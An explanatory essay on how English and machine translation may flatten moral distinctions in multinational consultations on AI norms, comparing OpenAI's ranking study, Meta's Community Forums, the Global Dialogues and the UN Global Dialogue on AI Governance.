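# English and machine translation in multinational deliberations on AI norms

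## What does it mean to deliberate about AI in English or through translation?

Companies that build AI systems, and public bodies that hope to govern them, now ask people in many countries how those systems should behave. The answers inform AI norms, which are rules or principles for AI behaviour, such as those OpenAI sets out for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Much of this consultation takes place in English or through software that translates to and from English. Languages differ in how they divide up moral matters, so the choice of language may affect what the people who write the norms hear.

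Developers consult the public because a model needs defaults. On a contested political question, it will either take a side or decline to, and the developer's choice reaches everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, gives roughly this reason, that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everybody. Public bodies have a broader purpose. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a space for governments and other interested parties to deliberate on AI. It followed six months of consultations, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

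Deliberations on AI norms differ in what they produce. OpenAI turned its participants' answers into proposed edits to the Model Spec, adopting some and setting others aside. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a more direct route. Researchers gathered public statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements, wrote them up as a "constitution" of plain-language principles, and trained a language model to follow it. In both cases, what one participant writes can, after several steps, affect what a model tells people on other continents.

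### Deliberation, surveys and rankings

Value elicitation is any procedure that collects people's moral or political judgements to help shape an AI system. Deliberation, a narrower term, means a structured discussion in which participants hear reasons and opposing views before they state a judgement.

Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out one well-established version. Organisers poll a random sample, send its members balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion with trained moderators and questions to competing experts. Then they ask the original questions again. Answers move, sometimes a lot. At a 2011 event in South Korea the share who thought the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. (That the second figure shows what the wider public would think, if it had the chance to learn more, is the claim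 of the people who run the method.)

OpenAI's study was a ranking exercise in which each participant ordered four candidate answers, explained the choice, and rated criteria for a good answer. Participants could add their own criteria, but *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same data, notes that they could not see what others had added. OpenAI says the method still needs more time for deliberation, among other things.

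This difference matters for language because people who rank answers only have to understand them, while people who deliberate also have to make themselves understood. That gives translation more chances to go wrong, but it also gives the group a chance to notice. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a case from outside AI, a 2024 process among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One group had named "justification" of the October 7 attack as a red line. When organisers and stakeholders reviewed the result, some worried that this would forbid any account of why the attack happened. After discussion, they agreed that justifying the attack means claiming it was morally right, while explaining it only means analysing its causes. A vote on the original sentence would probably have left that ambiguity unresolved.

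### Four ways to arrange the languages

The simplest arrangement is to use only English as a lingua franca, a language shared by people with different first languages. This costs little, and everyone reads the same words. OpenAI's study came close to this arrangement. Participants had to read English but could write their reasons in their native language.

Organisers can instead run separate groups in national languages. Konya and colleagues began this way, with one group of Israeli Jews, one of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and one of Palestinian citizens of Israel, each working in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. Nobody has to translate within such a group, but comparing the groups' results is difficult. The organisers placed a Hebrew statement about equal rights regardless of origin or nationality and an Arabic one calling for justice, equality and liberation for all under the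 shared value "equality". They warned that the label captured only what the statements had in common.

With human interpretation, participants meet in one room and interpreters translate speech live. The European Parliament's *Which languages are in use in the Parliament?* counts 24 official languages and therefore 552 possible combinations. That is too many to staff directly, so a speech sometimes passes through English, French or German before it reaches the listener. The European Commission calls this relay and gives the example of Finnish being interpreted into Slovak through French. *Fostering Multilingual Deliberation through Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kalampokis, Karacapilidis and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier research to say that interpreters slow the exchange down and tend to simplify, standardise and neutralise what people say. The paper counts the neutralising partly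 as a benefit, since it can calm the discussion. Neutralising could equally remove words that a speaker chose with care.

The newest arrangement is a shared platform with machine translation, where participants read and write in their own languages. Konya and colleagues used one for their joint phase of about 120 people. Google's translation service produced Hebrew, Arabic and English versions of every statement in real time, and the organisers told participants this. Such platforms are attractive because they could include many more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI tools for deliberation add little cost per extra participant, and lists real-time translation among the things language models can now do.

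### How machine translation works, and why English sits in the middle

Machine translation is automatic translation by a dedicated system or a general language model. Developers of dedicated systems train a neural network on parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). The network converts a source sentence into numbers, then produces the target sentence piece by piece, favouring probable continuations given the source and the words so far. When the target language must specify something the source leaves open, the output tends to follow whatever was common in the training text.

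Machine translation quality depends heavily on how much parallel text (text paired with its translation) exists. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages, reports a clear change in quality above about one million parallel documents, most of them single sentences. Most parallel text has English on one side. The training data in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) contain 963 million tokens (word fragments) for Hindi paired with English, but 37 million for Hindi paired with Chinese. For Lao, the figures are 43 million and about 84,000.

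To translate Hindi into Lao, a developer may first translate the Hindi into English and then the English into Lao. English serves as the pivot, or intermediate, language. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes this technique as common practice.

Grammatical gender is an easily counted example of what translation through English can lose. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives the example of a Bulgarian woman's "I am happy", which Google's system at the time translated into French with the masculine *heureux*, most likely because the sentence had passed through English, where "happy" has no gender. Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, measured the effect between French and Italian. When women spoke about themselves, 19.2%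 of the relevant words had the correct feminine form after translation via English, compared with 29.4% via Spanish. The measure understates accuracy because it counts any word that differs from the reference translation as a miss, but masculine forms scored 48.7% via English on the same measure. German has three genders but did no better than English (18.4%), perhaps because its adjectives show gender less often than Spanish ones do, so the distinction is more often missing where the sentence needs it.

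A modern language model can translate between two other languages without a visible English step, but English may still be present internally. When researchers asked Llama 2, a Meta model trained on text that was almost 90% English, to translate a word between two other languages, its middle layers often held the English equivalent. This varies between models. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites Japanese-adapted models that default to Japanese, and evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some representations that belong to no particular language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that internal representations are largely centred on English, but not for every kind of word.

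### Flattening

Gender endings rarely matter to a moral question. But suppose a language has two words (both invented here), *ta* for a division that gives everyone the same and *mo* for one that gives each person what they need. A translation system that renders both as "fair" loses that distinction.

A school asks how an AI tutor should divide its time among pupils. One participant writes that equal time for every pupil would be *ta* but not *mo*, so she opposes it. Both words are translated into English as "fair", so English readers see her saying that equal time would be fair but not fair.

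This is flattening: the loss of a distinction that mattered to a speaker's judgement, because different source concepts receive the same wording in translation. In mathematical terms it is a many-to-one mapping. Write *t* for the translation and *v* for the participant's verdict on a policy that someone describes to her with a given word. Flattening occurs when

*t*(*ta*) = *t*(*mo*), although *v*(*ta*) ≠ *v*(*mo*).

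She rejects a policy that is merely *ta* and accepts one that is *mo*. Once both words are translated as "fair", no procedure can recover her answers from that word alone, because the same input would have to produce both a no and a yes. Cabrera and Niehues make the same point about gender, that nobody, including a human translator, can preserve information that is no longer there.

The condition about verdicts matters because translation often merges words, and this counts as flattening only if someone's judgement depends on the difference. The definition also concerns the wording that readers receive, which may convey much less than English can. A translator who saw the problem could preserve the distinction by writing "equal, but blind to need".

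Translation out of English has the opposite problem. The translator must pick *ta* or *mo* for "fair". English "you" shows neither number nor gender, as Alastruey and colleagues point out, so it requires a similar choice in languages that mark them. Speakers of the other language then answer a narrower question than the one English readers see.

Organisers often check such work by back-translation, which means translating the text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. (Engineers also use the term for a way of making synthetic training data.) The check catches gross errors. But if "fair" is translated as *ta* and then back as "fair", the two versions match perfectly, and the person checking can't tell that *mo* was available. When the original word is *mo*, and it comes back from "fair" as *ta*, the change is visible to anyone who knows the language well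 enough not to accept *ta* as a synonym.

### One contribution, from briefing to model

Translation may erase the distinction that the participant with views on the AI tutor wants to make before she has written anything. Organisers often draft in one language. Konya and colleagues, for example, wrote the prompts for their joint phase in English, translated them with Google's service and had native speakers refine them. If organisers ask in the briefing whether equal time would be "fair" and the translation uses *ta*, she can only answer yes, because equal time is *ta* by definition.

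Then she has to word her own view. If she writes in English, she may merge the two words herself. In her own language she can keep them apart, but a platform that translates live may ask her to be brief, as the peacebuilding organisers did to reduce translation errors, and she could easily cut a clause explaining what she means by *mo*. The platform then translates her text within seconds, and other participants read the translation before any human has reviewed it.

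Participants who deliberate through translation vote on the version of a statement they are shown. Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group, so a statement with 95%, 92% and 84% support scores 84%. A high score means that every group approved of its own version, but it cannot show that the versions meant the same thing. A statement with a vague word might score higher than one with a precise word, because each group can interpret the vague word in its own way. Konya and colleagues did not test for this, although they did have native speakers compare the final statements across languages.

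Summarising merges criteria further. In the OpenAI data, Hitzig and colleagues started with an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt and cut them to about four, partly by having a language model combine those that seemed redundant. Two criteria that both read "be fair" would look redundant even if their writers meant different things. The short list matched the crowd's overall ranking of answers about as well as the full list did (76% against 75% of comparisons), which suggests that the average participant lost little. Because the test uses the crowd's overall ranking, it provides little evidence about whether a minority's unusual distinction survived. Hitzig and colleagues say the short list often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

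Somebody then writes the norm. OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated process to turn individual reactions into general rules, and did not take the final proposals back to participants. A rule written this way might be "The tutor should divide its time fairly."

Last, a model has to apply the rule, perhaps for a pupil writing in the participant's own language. OpenAI concedes that the Model Spec is underspecified and that its interpretation depends on the model reading it. English may enter at this step too. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that they translate tasks into English and plan in English. When explicitly told to reason in the task's language, the models Gemma and Sarvam complied in 0.79% and 0.08% of runs in non-Latin scripts, respectively. In an opinion piece, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance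 Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, Schlaepfer (2026) warns that reasoning through English risks importing norms encoded in English. But without the translation tool, the agents that had relied on it most behaved less consistently across languages. Consistency is useful, but if "fairly" has settled on *ta*, the tutor will be consistently wrong in this participant's view.

### Exclusion, unequal influence and flattening

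Complaints about English in these consultations tend to run together exclusion, unequal influence and flattening.

OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English biased their selection. Machine translation directly addresses this kind of exclusion, and *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) recommends it to lower language barriers and make participants more equal. But of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, Meta's system translates into only about 1,200 with what its developers call non-trivial performance, and understands just over 400 sufficiently well.

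Unequal influence means that some participants are heard more than others. A fluent speaker may dominate a discussion in English, and a large language group may outvote a small one. Konya and colleagues addressed differences in group size by computing results separately for each side, so that no group gained from having sent more people.

Flattening concerns what anyone can say, and it can persist when the other two problems are gone. If ten bilingual participants have equal votes and excellent English, no one in the room is excluded or silenced, but they may still have only the word "fair" to vote on. Holding the discussion entirely in the language of *ta* and *mo* keeps the distinction between the two words but excludes everyone who does not speak that language. A translating platform lets those people take part, but its translations may lose the distinction. To find out whether that happened,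 someone has to compare what participants meant with what the others read, because attendance figures do not record it.

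## Which languages have deliberations on AI norms used?

Anyone comparing what participants meant with what others read first needs to know which languages the participants used. Some organisers of consultations on AI norms have published this information. Others have published the number of participants, the countries and the results, but not the languages.

### OpenAI's ranking study

OpenAI's participants had to read English but could write in their own language. They came originally from more than 50 countries. About a third lived in the US, and others lived in places such as Mexico, Kenya, Chile and Japan. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about how a model should respond. Each prompt had four candidate answers. OpenAI generated three of them to cover a realistic spread of opinion and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

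Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers) instructed to apply the Spec. The model ranked the same four answers as the participants, and OpenAI compared its ranking with each of theirs. Where the rankings differed widely, the researchers looked for a rule that needed clearer wording or a different principle. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

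Ranking helps participants whose moral vocabulary doesn't fit English. The participant who distinguishes *ta* (equal shares) from *mo* (shares according to need) can rank an answer that recommends more tutoring time for struggling pupils above one that recommends equal time for every pupil. OpenAI then learns which answer she prefers without relying on the word "fair". But this works only if the candidate answers happen to differ in the right way, and OpenAI chose the candidates. If all four propose equal time in different tones, her ranking shows only which tone she prefers.

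Her written reasons are more vulnerable to translation errors. When a researcher proposed a change to the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model classify participants' written justifications as supporting it, refuting it or not commenting on it. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether anyone translated the non-English justifications first, or how many people wrote one. A model that misread *mo* as plain "fair" would still return "supports", so this check would not reveal the error.

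OpenAI also calculated agreement for separate parts of the Spec, using the conversations that GPT-5 Thinking had graded as most relevant to each. Agreement was high on fairness and on honesty and objectivity. This is weak evidence that people in 19 countries mean the same thing by fairness, because the figure is based on comparing rankings, and everyone who produced one could read English.

OpenAI attributes its study's selection bias partly to requiring participants to read English, but it does not estimate the size or direction of that bias. In Japan or Chile, adults who read English comfortably are probably better educated than average and more used to English terms for political ideas. If so, the study left out many of the people whose answers would show flattening most clearly. The study also had no group discussion, so participants could not ask each other what a word meant.

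### Separate discussions in each country

Meta avoided translation between participants by having each country deliberate separately. It runs its Community Forums, deliberations about its products and policies, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the October 2023 forum, 1,545 participants discussed what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. The 336 participants in Brazil deliberated in Portuguese, the 402 in Germany in German, the 414 in Spain in Spanish and the 393 in the US in English. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the event as "four independent deliberations" because the polling firm YouGov recruited each national sample independently.

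The forum was an online version of Stanford's Deliberative Polling, with surveys before and after. Participants considered 38 policy proposals in small video groups, on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had not spoken.

A German participant could use any German moral term, and the others in her group would understand it. But participants in all four countries rated proposals from a common agenda, which had to be put into four languages before the discussion began. One topic was whether chatbots should be allowed to discuss things that some people might find offensive. A German translator might choose *beleidigend*, which is closer to "insulting", or *anstößig*, which is closer to "indecent". Even if a group discussed that difference at length, its members would still be rating the proposal with the word the translator had chosen.

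How much this matters depends on the comparison. Write *O*(*c*) for the percentage of people in country *c* who hold an opinion, and *w*(*c*) for the points that the local wording of the question adds or takes away. The survey then records

*S*(*c*) = *O*(*c*) + *w*(*c*).

If *w* stays constant, it cancels out when we subtract the "before" figure from the "after" figure in one country. It does not cancel out when we subtract one country from another. Before deliberating, 77.6% of Brazilian participants and 49.8% of American ones thought AI had a positive impact. Some of that gap of 27.8 points could come from wording. The shares then rose by 4.1 points in Brazil and 4.6 in the US, and wording is a less likely explanation for those changes, unless the discussion altered how people understood the question. (It might have. Learning what a term covers is part of deliberating.)

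Meta's forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Comparing their answers with the participants' helps to show that deliberation caused the changes, but it cannot reveal a badly translated question, assuming both groups in a country answered the same version.

One result in the report by Chang and colleagues is worth checking for a translation effect. Brazilians had the most positive view of AI overall, yet only around 50% of them agreed that chatbots were saving many companies time and resources by automating tasks, compared with over 70% in each of the other three countries. Brazilians may have seen less of this at work, or the Portuguese sentence may have made a stronger claim than the English one. The percentages can't show which explanation is right, but a bilingual reader could begin to find out by spending a few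 minutes comparing the two questionnaires.

The languages used in Meta's later forums are harder to establish. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should interact with people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) again treats each country's deliberation as independent. Neither its summary nor Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* names any languages.

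Participants in two of the countries probably deliberated in Turkish and Arabic. The other three countries are multilingual, and English has official status in all of them. If the organisers used English there, many participants will have deliberated in a language they don't speak at home, and the forum would share some of the selection problem that OpenAI reported. If they used Hindi, Hausa or Zulu, they needed translated briefings, and it would be useful to know who wrote and checked them. The language also matters for interpreting the results, because participants supported AI agents tailored to their culture or region more than standardised ones, and it is unclear whether they expressed that preference in a language of the region.

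Meta names no languages for the November 2025 forum either. It lists 503 participants in India and the US, and two guiding questions about how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. In Meta's general description of the forums, people take turns speaking in groups of 8 to 10 on an AI-moderated platform.

Academic researchers have organised smaller discussions. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings of laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024, which lasted either three and a half or six hours. Participants discussed a desirable future with generative AI in education, public service, or arts and culture. They explored consequences, assessed risks, identified who would be affected and proposed measures. An unfamiliar concept such as *mo* is more likely to come up in this format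 than in a questionnaire, because participants list the concerns themselves and can explain them.

The abstract does not name the languages. The recommendations appeared in an English-language paper that also compared the countries, so translation may have happened during the analysis. To find any flattening from translation at that stage, one would need the participants' notes or recordings as well as the recommendations.

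An international citizens' dialogue about the internet, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, included AI as one of its topics. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the organisers translated background videos into local languages, and people talked in groups before each filling in a questionnaire. Like Meta's 2023 forum, the dialogue let people talk freely in their own language and then collected their views on a standard form.

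### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, brings speakers of different languages into the same discussion. Its Global Dialogues are online collective dialogues, in which participants write short answers and vote on one another's. About 1,000 people from more than 70 countries take part in each round, and in 2025 the organisers scheduled a round every two months.

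Prolific, the firm that recruits the participants, gives the most detailed account of the languages. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, writes that the organisers translate the questions into seven languages automatically, then have people adapt them culturally. Participants then spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, a platform that translates their answers for everyone else in real time. Banks does not list the languages.

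The organisers' descriptions confirm only part of this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page lists the same partners, gives a session length of 15 to 60 minutes and says the dataset will be open, but does not mention translation. In a post on the findings, Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, confirms that the dialogues cover 70 countries and run every two months, but does not name the languages. The figure of seven languages therefore rests on a supplier's case study, which is promotional material. The figure is at least technically plausible, since Remesh's manual for the feature, *Multi-Language Conversations*, gives a maximum of ten.

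According to the manual, the organiser picks a primary language and writes the questions in it. Each participant chooses one of the available languages on arrival and then sees everything in that language. When she submits an answer, the platform translates it into the other participants' languages so that they can vote on it. Moderators see all answers in the primary language during and after the session. A participant whose language isn't available has to pick one of those on offer.

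With seven languages and more than 70 countries, many participants must be taking part in a language other than their first. A Swahili speaker might use English, and a Quechua speaker Spanish. Prolific balances the sample by region, and in some regions also by sex and country, so a region with 8.5% of the world's population supplies 8.5% of participants. Banks mentions no quota for first language. The sample could therefore match the world's population by region and still contain very few people writing in the language they think about morality in.

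A participant who writes *mo* on such a platform can't easily discover that others read "fair", because she sees her own text and they see the translation. Someone who reads both languages could discover it from Remesh's data export, which keeps the original answers next to the translations. Remesh's announcement *Multi-Language Conversations*, which has the same title as the manual, warns that it is currently impossible to get complete accuracy and capture cultural nuances, and that the feature may not be appropriate for subjects with very specific nuances. It suggests that native speakers translate the questions and findings in such cases. The company was addressing brands doing market research, but the warning applies at least as well to a consultation on moral norms.

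Translation may have added meaning to some of the published findings. In one round, 36.3% of participants said that an AI had at some moment seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. The organisers asked what had given people this impression, and Agnew quotes some replies in English. One is "She understood exactly what I meant", which 34 participants agreed with, and another begins "When he says he understands human feelings", which 39 agreed with. An English speaker who calls a chatbot "she" seems to be treating it as a person. But a Spanish speaker might have written no pronoun, or used the feminine because the Spanish word for "intelligence" is feminine, and the translation software would then have supplied "she". The participant may also have written in English and chosen "she" deliberately. The original answers would show where the pronoun came from, which affects the finding because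 the question was about machine consciousness.

Agnew also reports that participants from Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected AI consciousness, while those from Southern Europe remained open to it. She suggests that cultural or religious worldviews may influence scepticism, and she may well be right. But region and language probably varied together, so some of the divide could come from the Arabic wording of "conscious". Separating the effects of region and language would require people from the same region to answer in different languages.

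Errors of this kind could also distort tests of language models, because the Collective Intelligence Project uses the answers as "ground truth" for testing how well models predict the views of particular groups. If the test data contained translations that had lost nuance, a model that reproduced the simplified views would score well.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is mainly a forum for governments and organisations, although individuals could submit written views. The UN's *FAQ* lists more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations at the Geneva meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. It links to the same FAQ, so the UN may have revised its count.

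Before the meeting, the UN received 1,532 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, as Aneja and Gupta note, and civil society organisations sent the largest share. It is unclear which languages the UN accepted, because neither its FAQ nor IISD's news report on the call, *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists them. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website is available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but the languages accepted for submissions may have been different. The UN has posted the submissions online, so readers could count the languages used.

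The submission by CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international network on digital rights, shows that at least one question on the form had a 300-word limit. Someone who uses a term with no English equivalent must explain it within that limit, which leaves less room for the argument than a familiar word like "fairness" would.

The UN then sorted the submissions by theme. Governments put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to a UN press release carried by IT-Online. The official theme for safety is "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which includes both accidents and attacks. English speakers often insist on the difference between safety and security, while the Spanish word *seguridad* means both. If the ranking used the official themes, it

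combined safety and security before translation could, so the distinction was lost for English speakers too.

Delegates' statements are another possible source. EJIL: Talk! reports that the statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a large coalition of developing countries) do not mention human rights, "dignity" or "freedom". The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The absence looks like a political choice. Translation seems unlikely to explain much of it, since "human rights" has a settled translation in every official UN language and diplomats know it. A search for English words could much more easily miss a less standard concept expressed in another language, because nobody would know which English word to look for.

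Readers can check what a delegate said in the room, but not easily. The United Nations publishes transcripts made by automatic speech recognition, with a notice that they are not official records.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. The UN presents the summary as the co-chairs' own observations, and chose this format so that countries could take part without the constraints of a formal negotiation. Negotiators who must agree on a text argue about its words, sometimes for days, and a delegate who dislikes a translation can hold out for a better one. But delegates in Geneva did not have to accept a common wording, so they had no comparable opportunity to dispute one.

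Language was also a subject of the Dialogue. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports a joint submission in which the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative argue that AI development remains heavily skewed towards English and a few other well-resourced languages. The FAQ lists the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs identified. The word "linguistic" appears once in that list, as one of six kinds of implication.

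### The designs compared

In this table, "not named" means that the organisers' public summary or abstract does not give the information.

| Case and date | Countries | Participants | Languages | Who translated | Did language groups meet? | What organisers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ranking study, 2025 | 19 | About 1,000 | English for reading, native language allowed for reasons | Not named | No group discussion | Changes to the Model Spec, dataset |
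| Meta forum, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English | No translation between groups | No | Results by country, from Chang and colleagues |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | Not named | Not named | No, five separate deliberations | Results report, from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Meta forum, November 2025 | India, US | 503 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Outline on Meta's forum page |
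| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 70 | About 1,000 a round | Seven, according to Banks | Software and human adapters for questions, software for answers | Yes, in writing | Findings in English, open dataset |
| Lay dialogues, July and August 2024 | Nigeria, Japan, Germany | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Recommendations, from Hohendanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 delegations | Over 3,000, plus 1,532 submissions | Website in six, submission languages not named | Not named | Yes, in Geneva | Co-chairs' summary, submissions |

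None of the accounts behind this table describes a test for flattening. The closest is the human adaptation of questions in the Global Dialogues, which could catch a misleading word in a question but doesn't cover the answers. Before the first round, the organisers also ran a pilot with 20 people to check timing, question flow and the technical set-up. With seven languages, that would be about three people per language, too few to reveal much about meaning even if the organisers had asked about it. The native speakers who compared final statements in the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding process worked with only three languages.

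Outsiders could still do some of this work. For the Global Dialogues, they could ask bilingual readers to compare a sample of original answers with the translations that other participants voted on, if the organisers release both. OpenAI's dataset might allow a similar comparison for the written reasons, if it preserves them as people wrote them. For Meta's 2023 forum, they could start by comparing the four versions of the questionnaire's 38 proposals.

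## Do some moral concepts lack an English equivalent?

A bilingual reader who compared the English and Portuguese questionnaires from Meta's 2023 forum might find a word whose meaning differs between them. The translator may have chosen the wrong word, in which case a better translator could fix the problem. Or the two languages may have no matching words, in which case there may be no better choice.

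People who say that a concept has no English equivalent may mean only that English has no single word for it. Others mean that no English paraphrase, however long, could convey it, or that people who speak only English cannot grasp the concept at all.

If English lacks only a word for a concept, expressing it takes more space. The German word *übermorgen*, for example, becomes "the day after tomorrow", which means the same thing. A missing paraphrase would be much worse, because nobody could then write a norm in English that relied on the concept. And if English speakers couldn't understand the concept even after learning the other language, a mixed group couldn't agree on such a norm in any language. English is therefore an obstacle in principle only if paraphrase or understanding fails. If only the word is missing, English is an obstacle in practice, and its seriousness depends on how much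 room people have to explain the concept.

For an AI norm, a paraphrase is good enough if it leads to the same verdicts as the original term, even in cases nobody considered when writing the norm. Those cases matter because a model will apply the norm in conversations that its writers never see.

### "Fair" as an untranslatable word

One of the most detailed arguments for non-equivalence is about an English word. In *English*, Wierzbicka (2006), a linguist whose first language is Polish, argues that "fair" has no equivalent in any other language. She notes that German speakers have borrowed the word and complain that something is *nicht fair*. She also quotes the legal scholar George Fletcher, who says that Hebrew speakers have borrowed it too but French speakers have not.

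Much of her evidence concerns which combinations of words sound natural. English speakers call a teacher "fair" but not "just", and a king in an old story "just" but not "fair". They call rules "fair" or "unfair", and laws "just" or "unjust". In Polish, *sprawiedliwy*, the usual translation of "just", also sounds natural when describing a teacher or a parent.

Wierzbicka builds a definition from examples like these. Someone who says "that's not fair" means that a person did something bad, and that others would say the same. They would say it because people who do things together know that they can't act in certain ways that would be bad for the others, and they trust one another not to. This person acted in such a way, so other people can tell him, "you can't do things like this". Equality isn't part of this meaning, since an only child can call her father "strict but fair" although he has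 no other children to treat the same. A translator who renders "fair" as *ta*, the invented word for equal shares, would therefore get it wrong, even if most English speakers mentioned equality when asked to define "fair".

Wierzbicka's definition of "fair" runs to about 140 words. She restricts herself as far as possible to simple words like "good", "know" and "want", which she believes have exact counterparts in every language. The reasoning, according to NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Cultural key words*, a catalogue of work that uses her method, is that languages differ enormously in how they organise meaning but all share a small set of concepts that speakers can use to explain the rest. If so, someone could translate her definition into Polish without losing anything, even though she denies that Polish has a word for "fair".

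The paraphrase is too broad. Suppose a man reads a colleague's private diary aloud at lunch. He did something bad, and others would say so. People who work together know that they can't do this sort of thing, because it would be bad for their colleagues, and they trust one another not to. Every part of the definition fits, yet most English speakers would call this cruel, or a betrayal, before they called it unfair. An extra line might fix the definition, or each fix might require another. Either way, defining a single word this carefully would take up almost half of a participant's 300-word answer to the UN.

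Language Log's *No word for fair?* finds weak evidence for a popular version of Wierzbicka's history, in which "fair" is distinctly Anglo and dates from the late 18th century, although it calls her own argument more subtle. Her claim about translation would hold even if that date were wrong. A harder problem is that English speakers themselves disagree about fairness. The University of Pittsburgh's online guide to keywords describes "fair" as notoriously slippery, and the fight over its meaning as part of the fight over social justice. Anyone asking whether a Polish word matches "fair" must first decide whose use of "fair" to compare it with.

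Psychologists and others have also listed fairness among the things that all human societies share, but Wierzbicka thinks they have mistakenly treated an English concept as universal. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A child in Warsaw surely protests when her brother gets more cake, even though Polish has no word for "fair". But if "fair" doesn't mean "equal", she can object to the unequal shares without having the English concept.

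The same argument applies to English as a lingua franca. Wierzbicka quotes and rejects a standard English grammar's claim that the language has "cultural neutrality". *Ethnopragmatics*, a work in the same tradition, lists "fair" and "reasonable" alongside the Japanese *wa* ("harmony") and *kunta*, a word for shame or feeling out of place from the Australian Aboriginal language Yankunytjatjara. On this view, organisers who ask people worldwide whether a model is "fair" are asking about a local concept.

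### Why a paraphrase might fall short

"Fair" is a value-laden term, meaning that it evaluates as well as describes. Translators can convey the description accurately but miss the evaluation. For example, English "impressed" is clearly positive, but its usual Italian translation, *impressionato*, is less so (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020, *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*).

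Philosophers usually call the ideas behind many such words thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams gave courage, brutality and treachery as examples, and contrasted them with thin concepts like good and right. A thick concept applies only if the facts are of a certain kind (being late doesn't make a man brutal), and it also gives people a reason to do or avoid something.

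Thick moral terms are hard to paraphrase because the evaluation they carry helps to determine which new cases they apply to. A foreigner might have a list of every act that people in a village have called treacherous, but no idea why they object to those acts. She couldn't tell from the list whether the word also fits a new case, such as selling a neighbour's data. A translator who reduces a thick term to a neutral description leaves the reader with a similar problem, since the description may match every past use of the term but fail when applied to a new case.

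Williams thought that an outside observer could understand what a concept was for, and learn to predict its use, without sharing the values behind it. The foreigner could ask the villagers what they have against treachery, and an English paraphrase could include their answer. Thick concepts are therefore an argument against short, neutral paraphrases, but not against English itself.

Barbara Cassin edited a dictionary of philosophical terms, the *Dictionnaire des intraduisibles* (2004), which appeared in English in 2014 as *Dictionary of Untranslatables*. By an untranslatable she means a term that people never finish translating because each attempt leaves something to correct, which is a less radical claim than the word suggests. Translations fall short partly because a word's meaning depends on the related words in its language. For example, a word for "just" has a different range of meaning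 in a language that has a separate word for "fair" than in one that doesn't. The dictionary's entries explain the terms at length, and they are good evidence that one-word equivalents fail but that an essay can convey the meaning much better.

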